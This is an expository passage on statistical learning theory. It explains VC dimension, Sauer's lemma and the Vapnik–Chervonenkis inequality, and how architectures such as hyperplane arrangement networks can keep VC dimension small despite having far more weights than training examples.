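# VC-dimension guarantees for neural networks with far more weights than training examples

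## Generalisation, VC dimension and overparametrised networks

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a trained program's ability to give correct answers on examples outside its training data. Statistical learning theory studies when this ability can be mathematically guaranteed. The classical guarantee for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, goes back to the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It depends on the VC dimension, a number that measures how freely a family of classifiers can label the same data. The smaller the VC dimension is relative to the number of training examples, the closer a classifier's error on the training data must be to its error on new examples.

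Many modern neural networks have more parameters than training examples. For the usual designs, the VC dimension can be at least as large as the number of parameters, which makes the guarantee vacuous. *VC Dimension of Partially Quantized Neural Networks in the Overparametrized Regime* (Wang and Scott, 2021) constructs exceptions, in which the parameters can far outnumber the examples while the VC dimension stays small enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

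### Training error and true error

Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trained a network to recognise what small colour photographs show. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for checking. The network has 1.97 million weights, about 39 for every training image, and on average over repeated runs it labels 94% of the held-out images correctly. Experience with curve fitting suggests that it should do much worse. A polynomial with more coefficients than data points can pass through every point and swing wildly in between, and large networks have the same kind of freedom: they can fit even randomly assigned labels. (Jordan also trained on mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the images, but copies of one photograph are not independent examples, so the count stays at 50,000.)

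A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. Once its p weights are set, the network computes one function from inputs to labels. The function class is the set of all classifiers that the network can compute as its weights vary. A network is overparametrised when p is greater than n, the number of training examples. A large network is not necessarily overparametrised, and Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that large language models in many cases are not.

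The theory is simplest with two labels, +1 and −1, which could indicate whether a photograph shows a cat. Suppose that all examples come independently from a fixed probability distribution over pairs of input and label. The training error of a classifier is the fraction of the n training examples that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same distribution wrong, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors. An empirical risk minimiser is a function whose training error, also called empirical risk, is the lowest in the class.

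The true error cannot be observed, but it is easy to estimate for a single function chosen before looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, the probability that the observed error on n examples differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 held-out images, the observed error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error at 95% confidence.

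The same calculation fails for training error, because training picks the function for its low error on those same examples. In a large enough class, some function will fit the sample by luck. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once, and therefore for whichever function training picks. Uniform convergence also justifies minimising training error. Suppose the two errors differ by at most ε for every function in the class, and call the function with the lowest true error the best. The minimiser's true error is at most ε above its training error, its training error is no higher than the best function's, and the best function's training error is at most ε above its true error. The minimiser's true error is therefore within 2ε of the best function's.

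*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, bounds the gap between training and test error for a class of M functions by adding up M small failure probabilities. With n training examples, the gap is then at most of order √(log M / n). A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, so the sum gives no useful bound.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

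Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided the difficulty by counting the different labellings a class can produce on a given set of points, instead of counting its functions. Two functions that agree on every training input have the same training error, however much they differ elsewhere. With two labels, n points have 2ⁿ possible labellings. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of that set, and its VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set it shatters. If there is no largest set, V is infinite.

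Straight lines in the plane are an example. Each line labels the points on one side +1 and those on the other side −1, and either side may be the positive one. Three points that do not lie on a common line have eight possible labellings. Two of these give all three points the same label, and a line with all three points on one side produces them. Each of the other six gives one point a different label from the other two, and a line that separates that point from the others produces it. Lines therefore shatter the three points. Sorrell also works through this standard first exercise in *VC Dimension and PAC Learnability*.

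Three points in a row behave differently, since no line separates the middle one from both its neighbours. This does not lower V, because one shattered set of the right size is enough. (Wilson describes V as the largest number of points for which the class can fit "any set" of that size. If "any" meant "every", lines in the plane would have a V of 2.)

Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line can label it +1 and the others −1. This is because each side of a line is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a side that contains the three outer points also contains the inner one. Otherwise, the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. No line can then label the ends of one diagonal +1 and the ends of the other −1, because the crossing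 point would have to lie on both sides of the line. So V = 3 for lines in the plane. In d dimensions, with hyperplanes in place of lines, the same reasoning gives V = d + 1. It relies on Johann Radon's 1921 theorem that any d + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions that contain them) overlap.

Infinite classes can have a very small V. For example, take the rules on the number line that label everything below some cut-off +1 and everything else −1. There are infinitely many such rules, but given any two points, none of them labels the left one −1 and the right one +1, so V = 1.

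### The growth function and Sauer's lemma

The growth function S(n) is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on n points. Up to n = V it equals 2ⁿ, by the definition of V. Beyond V it falls behind, and Sauer's lemma limits how fast it can still grow. For n ≥ V,

S(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,V) ≤ (en/V)^V,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n and e is about 2.718. Growth that was exponential becomes polynomial. For lines in the plane and four points, the lemma allows 15 labellings out of 16, and lines in fact produce 14. For 100 points it allows 166,751, out of roughly 10³⁰.

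The proof is by induction on the number of points, n. Of the labellings that the class produces on the first n − 1 points, suppose a extend to the last point in only one way and b extend in both ways. The class then produces a + b labellings on n − 1 points and a + 2b on all n. The b labellings that extend both ways cannot shatter any V of the first n − 1 points, because the class would then shatter those V points together with the last one, making V + 1. By induction, a + b is at most the limit for dimension V on n − 1 points, and b is at most the limit for dimension V − 1. By Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients, these two limits sum to the stated limit for n points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved a version with a slightly higher limit, n^(V+1) + 1. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each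 published the sharp form in 1972.

### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality

The main result connects the growth function to uniform convergence. Whatever the source of the examples, the probability that some function in the class has a generalisation gap above ε is at most

8 · S(n) · exp(−nε²/32).

These are the constants in Nowak (2009), *The Proof of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) Inequality*. In the original 1971 inequality, the bound is 4·S(2n)·exp(−nε²/8) for n ≥ 2/ε².

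Nowak's proof uses a "ghost sample", a further n examples from the same source that exist only in the argument. If some function's training error differs from its true error by more than ε, then with probability at least one half its error on the ghost sample differs from its training error by more than ε/2. Replacing the true error with the ghost-sample error doubles the probability bound and halves the threshold, but it removes the unobservable true error and leaves only mistakes on finitely many points. Training and ghost examples are interchangeable, so the proof can randomly flip the sign of the difference in error between each pair without changing any probability. Treating the two samples separately then doubles the bound again and lowers the threshold to ε/4.

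With the training examples held fixed, only the coin tosses are random. The class has at most S(n) different patterns of mistakes on n points, and each pattern crosses the threshold with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/32), by Hoeffding's inequality. Multiplying the three factors of 2 gives the 8 in the bound.

The bound now depends on whether the exponential shrinks faster than S(n) grows. If S(n) is polynomial, it always does eventually. If the class shatters sets of every size, S(n) is 2ⁿ, or about exp(0.69n), while the exponential's decay rate, ε²/32, never exceeds 0.032, so their product grows with every new example.

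### How fast the gap shrinks

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a usable formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most

√( 32 · (V·ln(en/V) + ln(8/δ)) / n ).

The logarithm next to V is an artefact of the method. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits its removal chiefly to Michel Talagrand's 1994 work on chaining, which groups functions that behave similarly instead of adding up their failure probabilities one by one. This gives the bound that Wang and Scott use, C·√((V + log(1/δ))/n), where C is an unspecified constant. For a fixed level of confidence, the bound on the gap is of order √(V/n). No general argument can improve on that order, because Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a matching lower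 bound on the number of examples that uniform convergence needs.

Errors fall faster when the class contains a function with zero true error, so that an empirical risk minimiser reaches zero training error. A function with true error ε classifies all n examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nε). The exponent now contains ε instead of ε², so the attainable error drops from order √(V/n) to order V/n. For V = 3 and n = 50,000, ignoring constants, this is a drop from 0.8% to 0.006%.

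Zero training error does not guarantee the V/n rate. The classical bound for an arbitrary function that fits all the examples has an extra factor of log(n/V), and some such functions do have errors that large. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, was the first to remove the factor completely, using a specially designed learning method. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that a much simpler method also works, which splits the examples into three equal parts, trains a classifier with zero training error on each, and takes a majority vote.

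Most real problems lie between the two extremes. In *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) constructed a learning method whose true error exceeds L*, the lowest true error in the class, by an amount of order √(L*·V/n) + V/n. No method can achieve a better order in the worst case. However, the constant in their bound is 2·10⁸, so even with L* = 0 the bound only drops below 100% once n is more than 200 million times V. This makes it useless for certifying an actual classifier.

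### When the guarantee is vacuous

In all these formulas, the class-dependent part is governed by the ratio V/n. The guaranteed gap shrinks to zero as n grows only if V/n does too. This happens when V is fixed or grows more slowly than n, for example as √n. Such a VC dimension is called sublinear. If V grows in proportion to n, for example as n/10, more examples don't improve the guarantee.

A bound can also be true but uninformative. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls a bound vacuous when it exceeds the largest value the loss can take. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so an upper bound of 130% rules nothing out. The table evaluates the explicit formula for 50,000 examples, the size of Jordan's training set, at 95% confidence. For V of 50,000 or more, it uses S(n) = 2ⁿ directly.

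| V | Guaranteed limit on the gap | √(V/n), without constants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 51% | 3.2% |
| 500 | 134% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 325% | 32% |
| 50,000 or more | 471% | 100% or more |

With V = 3 the guarantee is loose but informative. A straight-line classifier that gets 5% of its training examples wrong has a true error of at most about 20%. With V = 500 the guarantee is vacuous, even though there are a hundred examples for each unit of V. Because the explicit constants are large, the limit falls below 100% only when n is about 200 times V, and below 10% only when n is about 37,000 times V.

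Suppose that V is at least p, the number of weights. An overparametrised network has p greater than n, so V is also greater than n, S(n) is 2ⁿ, and the network is in the bottom row of the table whatever its design. Wang and Scott therefore call the √(V/n) bound useless for overparametrised networks whenever V is at least proportional to the number of weights. Other kinds of guarantee have a similar problem when every weight adds to the bound. In *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, Vashishtha (2026) evaluated a standard PAC-Bayes bound, which is based on how far training moves a probability distribution over the weights. For networks of up to 4.2 million weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the bound was above 940%.

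Better constants would not help when V is large. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that if a class shatters some set of 2n points, then for every method of learning from n examples there is a source of data on which some function in the class makes no errors, but the method has a probability of at least 1/7 of ending up with a true error of at least 1/8. The source draws its inputs from the 2n shattered points. The training examples cover at most half of these points, and knowing their labels does not help predict the rest, because the class contains a function for every way of completing the labelling. If V were at least p for Jordan's network, its class would shatter a set of 39n points, far more than the 2n the theorem requires.

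The theorem concerns the worst source of data, and photographs of cats and lorries are evidently not that, since the network predicts well on them. A guarantee that explains this success has to use facts about the data, facts about the weights that training finds, or a VC dimension V well below the number of weights p. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality allows the last of these because p does not appear in it. A network with p far above the number of training examples n still has the full guarantee if V is small enough relative to n.

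## Why the number of weights does not fix the VC dimension

A network's VC dimension V can be far above or far below its number of weights p. In the networks theorists have studied most, V still rises with p, because nearly every extra weight lets them produce new labellings.

### One weight and an infinite VC dimension

Take the classifiers on the number line that label x with the sign of sin(ωx). The only weight, ω, sets how fast the wave oscillates. For every n, this class shatters the n points 2π/10, 2π/100, and so on down to 2π/10ⁿ. LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*, a teaching page from a French computer science laboratory, gives the proof. Number the points from 1 to n, pick any labels for them, and set

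ω = ½ · (1 + the sum of 10^i over every point i with the label −1).

Apart from the added 1 and the factor of ½, the decimal digits of ω encode the labels. For the points x = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with labels +1, −1 and +1, ω is ½ · (1 + 100) = 50.5. At the first point, the sine's argument, 2πωx, is 10.1π, which is five full turns plus 0.1π, so the sine is positive. At the second point the argument is 1.01π and the sine is negative, and at the third it is 0.101π and the sine is positive.

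The general case works the same way. At point j, the angle ωx is π times the sum of 10^(−j) and the terms 10^(i−j), one for each point i with label −1. Terms with i above j are multiples of 10, so they add only full turns. Terms with i below j add up to less than 1/9, and 10^(−j) is at most 1/10, so together they add an angle between 0 and 0.22π. The term with i = j appears only if point j has label −1, and it adds π. The sine is therefore negative at the points labelled −1 and positive at the others. This works for every n, so V is infinite.

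The class shatters almost every finite set of points. Harman, Kulkarni and Narayanan proved that if the points are linearly independent over the rational numbers, some ω brings sin(ωx) as close as one likes to any chosen values between −1 and 1 at those points. Points drawn at random from an interval are linearly independent in this sense with probability 1.

Unlimited precision does matter. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, point out that V is still infinite if the inputs are whole numbers of any size. For two-layer sine networks whose inputs are whole numbers up to a fixed limit, they prove that a multi-class counterpart of V is at most of order p, up to logarithmic factors. A short count gives a similar result for the single wave. For a whole number x, sin(ωx) repeats each time ω grows by 2π, and it crosses zero 2x times per repeat.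 For n whole numbers up to M, these crossings divide the range of ω at no more than 2nM values, so the class has at most 4nM labellings, one for each dividing value and one for each gap. Shattering requires 2ⁿ labellings. If M is one million, 4nM is less than 2ⁿ from n = 27 onwards, so V is at most 26.

### Eight million weights and a VC dimension of 100

A linear network shows the opposite. Its layers only compute weighted sums, without adding constants (biases) or applying an activation function, the simple fixed function that normally follows each sum. Suppose it has 100 inputs, hidden layers of 1,000 units, ten weight matrices, and one output, whose sign is the label (zero counts as +1). The first matrix has 100,000 weights, the eight between hidden layers have a million each, and the last has 1,000, for a total of 8,101,000.

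Multiplying the ten matrices together gives a single row of 100 numbers, v, and the network's label for an input x is the sign of the weighted sum v·x. Training can adjust eight million weights, but the function depends on them only through v. The network can produce any v if one unit in the first hidden layer has v as its incoming weights, a chain of weights equal to 1 carries that unit's output to the end, and all other weights are 0. The function class therefore consists of the half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, as it would for a single layer with 100 weights.

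For this class V is exactly 100. The network shatters the 100 inputs that have a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, because setting each entry of v to the desired label gives every labelling. It cannot shatter 101 inputs, because any 101 vectors in 100 dimensions have a weighted sum equal to zero with coefficients that are not all zero. Reversing the signs if necessary makes at least one coefficient negative. No v can then label the inputs with negative coefficients −1 and the rest +1, because multiplying each v·x by its coefficient would give no negative number and at least one positive number, yet the total must be zero. Lecture notes from the University of Michigan prove the general rule that V is at most m if the real-valued functions behind a class of classifiers form a vector space of dimension m.

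With a million training examples, this network has eight weights per example. The explicit formula from the previous section still limits its generalisation gap to 18% at 95% confidence, just as it would for a single layer of 100 weights. Doubling the width to 2,000 raises p to about 32 million and leaves V at 100. A flat boundary doesn't require eight million weights, so the example shows only that overparametrisation does not in itself rule out a guarantee. A useful network also has to be non-linear, and the VC dimension of a non-linear network is harder to keep small.

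### Counting the labellings of a threshold network

The usual link between the number of weights p and the VC dimension V comes from counting labellings. The count is easiest for networks of threshold units, which output +1 or −1 depending on which side of a hyperplane their input lies on. Suppose a network has U such units and p weights, including biases, and we count the labellings it can produce for n fixed inputs, where n > p.

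A unit with w weights, one of them its bias, has a VC dimension of w. By Sauer's lemma, it can produce at most (en/w)^w patterns of +1 and −1 on n fixed points. This applies directly to the first layer, whose units receive the inputs themselves. Once the patterns of the first layer are settled, each second-layer unit also receives n fixed points, namely lists of +1s and −1s, so the lemma applies to it as well. Working through the layers and multiplying gives

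S(n) ≤ the product of (en/w)^w over all units ≤ (enU/p)^p.

The last step uses the concavity of the logarithm: for a given total of p weights, the product is largest when all units have equally many. If the network shatters the n inputs, then 2ⁿ ≤ (enU/p)^p. For two or more units, solving for n gives

V ≤ 2p · log₂(eU).

The number of units U cannot exceed the number of weights p, so the VC dimension V is at most of order p log p. Thomas Cover proved a bound of this order in his 1964 doctoral thesis, and Eric Baum and David Haussler proved an explicit version in 1989. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives a bound of the same order from one rule for combining units within a layer and another for combining layers. For a network with a million weights and 1,000 units, the explicit bound is about 23 million.

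The count also explains the sine example. Sauer's lemma limits how many patterns a threshold unit can produce as its weights vary, but there is no such limit for sin(ωx), because it keeps changing sign as ω grows, even at a single x.

V may be far below the limit of 23 million. That limit comes from counting each unit's full set of patterns for every setting of the earlier units, and a given network may produce only a tiny fraction of those combinations. To show that the classical guarantee fails for a large network, one must find a large set of inputs that the network shatters.

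### Threshold networks that reach the limit

Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, constructed threshold networks with two hidden layers whose V is of order p log p. This showed that the logarithm cannot be removed from the p log p bound. Many researchers had expected it to be an artefact of the proof, because a single threshold unit has a V equal to its number of weights, and it seemed implausible that a network's V could exceed the sum of its units' V.

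His construction uses a size N, a power of two. Each input in the shattered set consists of a row from 1 to N, a column from 1 to N, and a position from 1 to log₂N. Labeling all the inputs amounts to filling an N-by-N table with strings of log₂N bits. Suppose first that every possible string occurs exactly once in each column. For each column and string, the network can then store the string's row number as a weight between 1 and N. To look up an entry, the network uses the input column to select one stored row number for each string. Two threshold units per string then check whether that number is at least the input row and at most the input row. Both checks succeed only for the string in that row. The second hidden layer then picks out the bit at the input position.

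To handle tables with repeated strings, Maass splits the rows into two halves and writes each half as the bitwise exclusive-or of two tables without repeats. This makes four tables, so the number of weights is still of order N², while the number of shattered inputs is N² log₂N.

For N = 1,024, the network has about 17 million connections and shatters 10.5 million inputs. The proven lower bound on V overtakes the number of connections only at N = 2¹⁷, when the network has about 275 billion connections. The extra logarithm therefore matters little in practice, but even a V merely proportional to p is too large for the guarantee to be useful when p far exceeds the number of training examples.

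Wang and Scott describe the architectures behind such lower bounds as "somewhat unconventional". That description fits the wiring of Maass's special network, but V can also be large without unusual wiring. Maass also proves the result for ordinary fully connected networks with at least two hidden layers, if the first is wide enough and the second has at least a few dozen units. Setting the surplus weights in such a network to 0 gives the special network. For example, a network with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 units in the first hidden layer and 40 in the second has about 100 million weights, and its V is at least 10.5 million.

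### Reading labels from the bits of a weight

Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) show in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that V is at most of order pℓ log p for such networks with ℓ layers. They also construct ReLU networks with a V of order pℓ log(p/ℓ). The two orders are the same unless a network has nearly as many layers as weights.

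The factor ℓ appears because ReLU units output real numbers. In a threshold network, the activation patterns of the early layers determine everything that later layers receive, so the count of sign patterns for each layer involves only that layer's weights. In a ReLU network, the signals still vary with the early weights even after we fix which units are active. The input to a unit in layer five is then a polynomial in the weights of all five layers, so the count for layer five has to include all of them. A first-layer weight therefore enters the count ℓ times and a last-layer weight once. These contributions total at most pℓ, and a bound on the number of sign patterns of polynomials gives the logarithmic factor.

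The matching construction uses a technique called bit extraction. Suppose that the network is to shatter 100,000 inputs, arranged in 10,000 groups of ten. For each group, write the ten desired labels as the binary digits of one number between 0 and 1, with 1 for one label and 0 for the other. These 10,000 numbers become weights of the first layer. An input has two parts, one that names a group and one that names a place from 1 to 10, and each part is a list with a single 1. The network then works as follows:

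1. The first layer multiplies the group part of the input by the 10,000 stored numbers. All products but one are zero, so the sum is the number stored for that group.
2. The next layers read its leading binary digits. To read five digits, they divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 32 equal parts and use ReLU units to test which part contains the number.
3. The network multiplies the number by 32 and subtracts the whole part. This removes the five digits it has read and moves the next five to the front.
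4. When it has read all ten digits, it combines each with the corresponding entry of the place part and outputs the digit at the named place.

By the formula of Bartlett and colleagues, this takes 13 layers and 11,090 weights, of which 10,000 store labels and the rest read them. Reading one digit at a time would use about 800 fewer weights but require 53 layers. In both versions V is at least 100,000, about nine times the number of weights. With 50,000 training examples, this network would have more than four examples per weight, so it would not be overparametrised, yet it could fit every labelling of some set of 50,000 inputs.

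The sine classifier is an extreme case of bit extraction. Multiplying ω by the input 2π/10^j moves the digit for point j to the front, and the periodicity of the sine discards everything before it, so a single step can read a digit at any position. ReLU networks must read the digits in order. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with p weights and ℓ layers cannot recover the last digit of an m-digit binary number if m is much larger than ℓ log(p/ℓ). Bit extraction therefore cannot give a lower bound of higher order than theirs on the VC dimension of ReLU networks.

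### Bounds for transformers

Two papers from 2026 analyse transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of T tokens (words or parts of words) and uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between positions. It uses the same weights for sequences of any length, so V might in principle be independent of T.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies hard attention, in which each position draws only on the positions with the highest score. For transformers with p weights, ℓ layers and sequences of length T, the VC dimension V is at most of order pℓ log(Tp), and some transformers reach order pℓ log(Tp/ℓ). V can therefore grow with length, but only slowly. In a model with a billion weights, going from a thousand tokens to a million increases log(Tp) by a quarter.

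In the transformers used to prove the lower bound, the input sequence contains every possible string of about log₂T labels, one string at each position, and the weights store the position of the correct string. The network attends to that position and reads the label there, so each stored position determines about log₂T labels. As in bit extraction, the network packs ℓ positions into a single number and shifts to the next one after each lookup, which gives the factor ℓ.

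Language models normally use softmax attention, which draws on all positions in proportions computed with the exponential function. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, prove that the VC dimension V of a fixed-size transformer with softmax attention grows no faster than T⁴, where T is the sequence length. They also construct a transformer for which V grows at least in proportion to T, so V can rise without limit while the number of weights p stays the same. Their upper bound on V implies a bound on the generalisation gap of order T²/√N for N training sequences, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, sequences of 1,000 tokens would require more than 10¹² training examples to bring this bound below 100%.

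Softmax transformers are less extreme than the sine classifier, even though they use the exponential function. Dooley and colleagues also prove that a fixed transformer cannot extract the k-th binary digit of a number in its input if k grows faster than T⁴.

The table collects these results and adds two types of network. Sigmoid networks use a smooth, S-shaped activation function, and piecewise polynomial networks use activation functions made of polynomial pieces. All entries omit constant factors, and the lower bounds hold only for some networks of each type.

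| Network | V is at most of order | Some networks reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold units | p log p | p log p | Maass |
| ReLU and other piecewise linear units | pℓ log p | pℓ log(p/ℓ) | Bartlett and colleagues |
| Piecewise polynomial units | pℓ² + pℓ log p | pℓ log(p/ℓ) | Bartlett and colleagues |
| Sigmoid units, two layers of width u | u²p² | p log p | Huang and Li |
| Hard-attention transformer | pℓ log(Tp) | pℓ log(Tp/ℓ) | Yang and colleagues |
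| Softmax transformer of fixed size | T⁴ | T | Dooley and colleagues |
| Sine units, whole-number inputs of any size | no limit | infinite | Huang and Li |

Every upper bound in the table that involves p is at least of order p, so none of these general bounds can give a useful guarantee for an overparametrised network, even though a particular architecture may have a much smaller V.

### Why coarse weights are not enough

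If the trouble comes from labels hidden in the digits of the weights, an obvious remedy is to allow fewer digits. Computers already store each weight in a fixed number of bits, b. A network with p such weights has at most 2^(bp) settings and so computes at most 2^(bp) functions. Shattering V points takes at least 2^V functions, one for each labelling, so

V ≤ bp.

The sine classifier has infinite V only if ω can have unlimited precision. If ω has 32 bits, V is at most 32. Similarly, the bit-extraction network with 11,090 weights can't shatter 100,000 points if its weights have only a few bits each, because that requires an average of at least nine bits per weight.

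For overparametrised networks the bound is still too weak. Even at the minimum of one bit per weight (b = 1), it equals p, which by definition exceeds the number of training examples. Jordan's image classifier, for example, has 1.97 million weights and was trained on 50,000 images. If each weight could take only two values, applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 2^p functions would limit the gap between training and test error to 370% at 95% confidence.

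The bound bp cannot be improved in general, because some networks attain it. Mertens and Engel (1996), in *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights*, consider a single threshold unit with N inputs whose weights can only be +1 or −1. It shatters the set of N + 1 points consisting of the origin and the N inputs with a single 1. The unit produces any given labelling when each weight equals the label of the corresponding input and the bias is +½ or −½, matching the sign of the origin's label. At the origin the sum is the bias alone, and at each other point the weight is larger in magnitude than the bias, so it determines the sign. The N weights and the two-valued bias take one bit each, and V equals the total number of bits, N + 1. V is also N + 1 with unrestricted real weights, so restricting the weights to one bit does not lower it.

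Restricting the weights to ±1 does reduce what the unit can do on typical data. For random inputs and a large number N of weights, Mertens and Engel quote a storage capacity of 0.83N with weights of ±1 and 2N with real weights. Storage capacity here means the number of inputs at which the unit can still produce half of all labellings. The VC dimension V is unaffected by this difference because one specially chosen set of points is enough to determine V.

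About half of the weights in Maass's networks, 8N² of them, depend on the labels. Each is a whole number from 1 to N, which takes log₂N bits. The networks shatter N² log₂N inputs, so they store one freely chosen label for every eight of these bits. The weights are already coarse, and making them coarser would remove only the logarithm from p log p.

Trained networks depend little on the low-order digits of their weights. Dooley and colleagues note that developers routinely train language models at high precision and then round the weights without a catastrophic loss of accuracy. This applies to the weights that training finds, but V depends on every setting of the weights that the architecture allows, including settings that no training run would reach.

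### What a small VC dimension requires

Inferring a large V from a large number of weights tacitly assumes that the architecture can use every weight, or at least a fixed share of them, to produce new labellings. Maass's networks and the bit-extraction networks satisfy this assumption by design. About half of the weights in the former and nearly all in the latter store labels, and the rest retrieve them. The linear network with 8,101,000 weights violates the assumption because changing its weights can affect the labels only by changing v. To combine a small V with a large p, an architecture has to violate the assumption while still allowing curved and disconnected decision regions.

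The counting argument suggests limiting the number of different signals that an early layer can send on. If that number is 1,000 for any one setting of the layer's weights, the later layers can only assign a label to each signal. Ten million weights in the later layers then produce at most 2^1000 labellings for each setting of the early layer, and another ten million would not raise that limit. V then depends on the early weights and the number of signals, however large the rest of the network is. Wang and Scott limit the signals with a layer of threshold units that sorts inputs into a limited number of cells. A different approach is to limit the size of the weights, since the bit-extraction networks need very large ones to separate neighbouring binary numbers.

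## Networks whose threshold layer sorts inputs into a limited number of cells

Wang and Scott analyse the hyperplane arrangement neural network (HANN), which uses k hyperplanes to divide the input space into cells and gives each cell a label. The part of the network that assigns the labels can have exponentially many weights without affecting the upper bound on the VC dimension.

### The layers of a HANN

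A HANN with d input features has three parts:

1. An optional linear layer computes r weighted sums of the features, with no activation function. Without this layer, r equals d.
2. A layer of k threshold units receives these sums and outputs a list of k signs, one for each unit's hyperplane.
3. The remaining layers turn the list of signs into a label. They can be any network that is able to compute every Boolean function of k inputs, that is, every way of assigning +1 or −1 to the 2^k possible lists.

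In symbols, the function class consists of all classifiers of the form

x ↦ h(sign(Wᵀx + b)),

where W is a d-by-k matrix of rank at most r, b is a list of k biases, and h is any Boolean function of k signs. Training can adjust W, b and h. The columns of W are the directions perpendicular to the hyperplanes, and the linear layer forces all k of them into a common r-dimensional space.

Wang and Scott illustrate the class with three lines in the plane. Suppose that the lines form a triangle, and that each threshold unit outputs + on the side of its line that contains the triangle. The lines create seven cells: the triangle, three regions that each share an edge with it, and three that touch it only at a corner. Crossing an edge of the triangle changes one sign, and passing through a corner changes two. No point lies on the far side of all three lines, so the eighth list of signs never occurs.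 The function h then acts as a lookup table, for example this one:

| Signs for lines 1, 2, 3 | Cell | Label |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | the triangle | +1 |
| − + + | across the edge on line 1 | −1 |
| + − + | across the edge on line 2 | −1 |
| + + − | across the edge on line 3 | −1 |
| − − + | beyond the corner of lines 1 and 2 | +1 |
| − + − | beyond the corner of lines 1 and 3 | +1 |
| + − − | beyond the corner of lines 2 and 3 | +1 |
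| − − − | none | never used |

Here the label is the product of the three signs. The region labelled +1 consists of four pieces that meet only at corners, and a single line could not produce such a region. If the lines are fixed, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to fill the seven entries in use.

Classifiers of this kind are older than HANNs. *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) describes a classifier that gives each cell of a hyperplane arrangement the majority label of the training examples inside it. This choice of labels minimizes the training error for the given hyperplanes. The book also shows how to build the classifier as a network with k threshold units in its first hidden layer and 2^k units in its second.

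### Counting the cells

A layer of k threshold units can output at most 2^k different sign patterns. Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks*, use this fact to show that a narrow layer limits what all later layers can compute. For k = 62, however, 2^k is about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, far too large to give a useful bound. Far fewer patterns occur when the units' hyperplanes lie in a low-dimensional space.

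In the plane, we can bound the number of cells by adding the lines one at a time. The first line divides the plane into two cells. The j-th line crosses the earlier lines in at most j − 1 points, which divide it into at most j pieces. Each piece cuts one existing cell in two, so the j-th line adds at most j cells. Therefore k lines create at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + k) cells, which is 7 for three lines and 1,954 for 62.

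The same argument works in r dimensions. The earlier hyperplanes cut a new hyperplane into pieces, and these pieces are themselves the cells of an arrangement of k − 1 hyperplanes in r − 1 dimensions. The maximum number of cells for k hyperplanes in r dimensions is therefore the sum of two earlier maxima, one for k − 1 hyperplanes in r dimensions and one for k − 1 hyperplanes in r − 1 dimensions. By Pascal's rule, the solution is

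C(k,≤r) = C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,r).

Robert Creighton Buck published this count in 1943. An arrangement has this many cells exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position, which for lines in the plane means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. The formula matches the bound in Sauer's lemma, with k hyperplanes in place of n points and r in place of V, and both proofs use the same recurrence.

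The linear layer matters because r can be much smaller than d. The signs depend only on the r weighted sums, so the number of cells is that of a hyperplane arrangement in r dimensions. With 100 features, 62 hyperplanes and no linear layer, all 2⁶² lists of signs can occur. A linear layer with r = 2 reduces the maximum to 1,954.

### An upper bound on the VC dimension

Two inputs in the same cell produce the same list of signs. The later layers receive only this list, so they give both inputs the same label, however many weights these layers have. This leads to a direct bound on the growth function S(n). Wang and Scott's proof instead uses a sample compression scheme.

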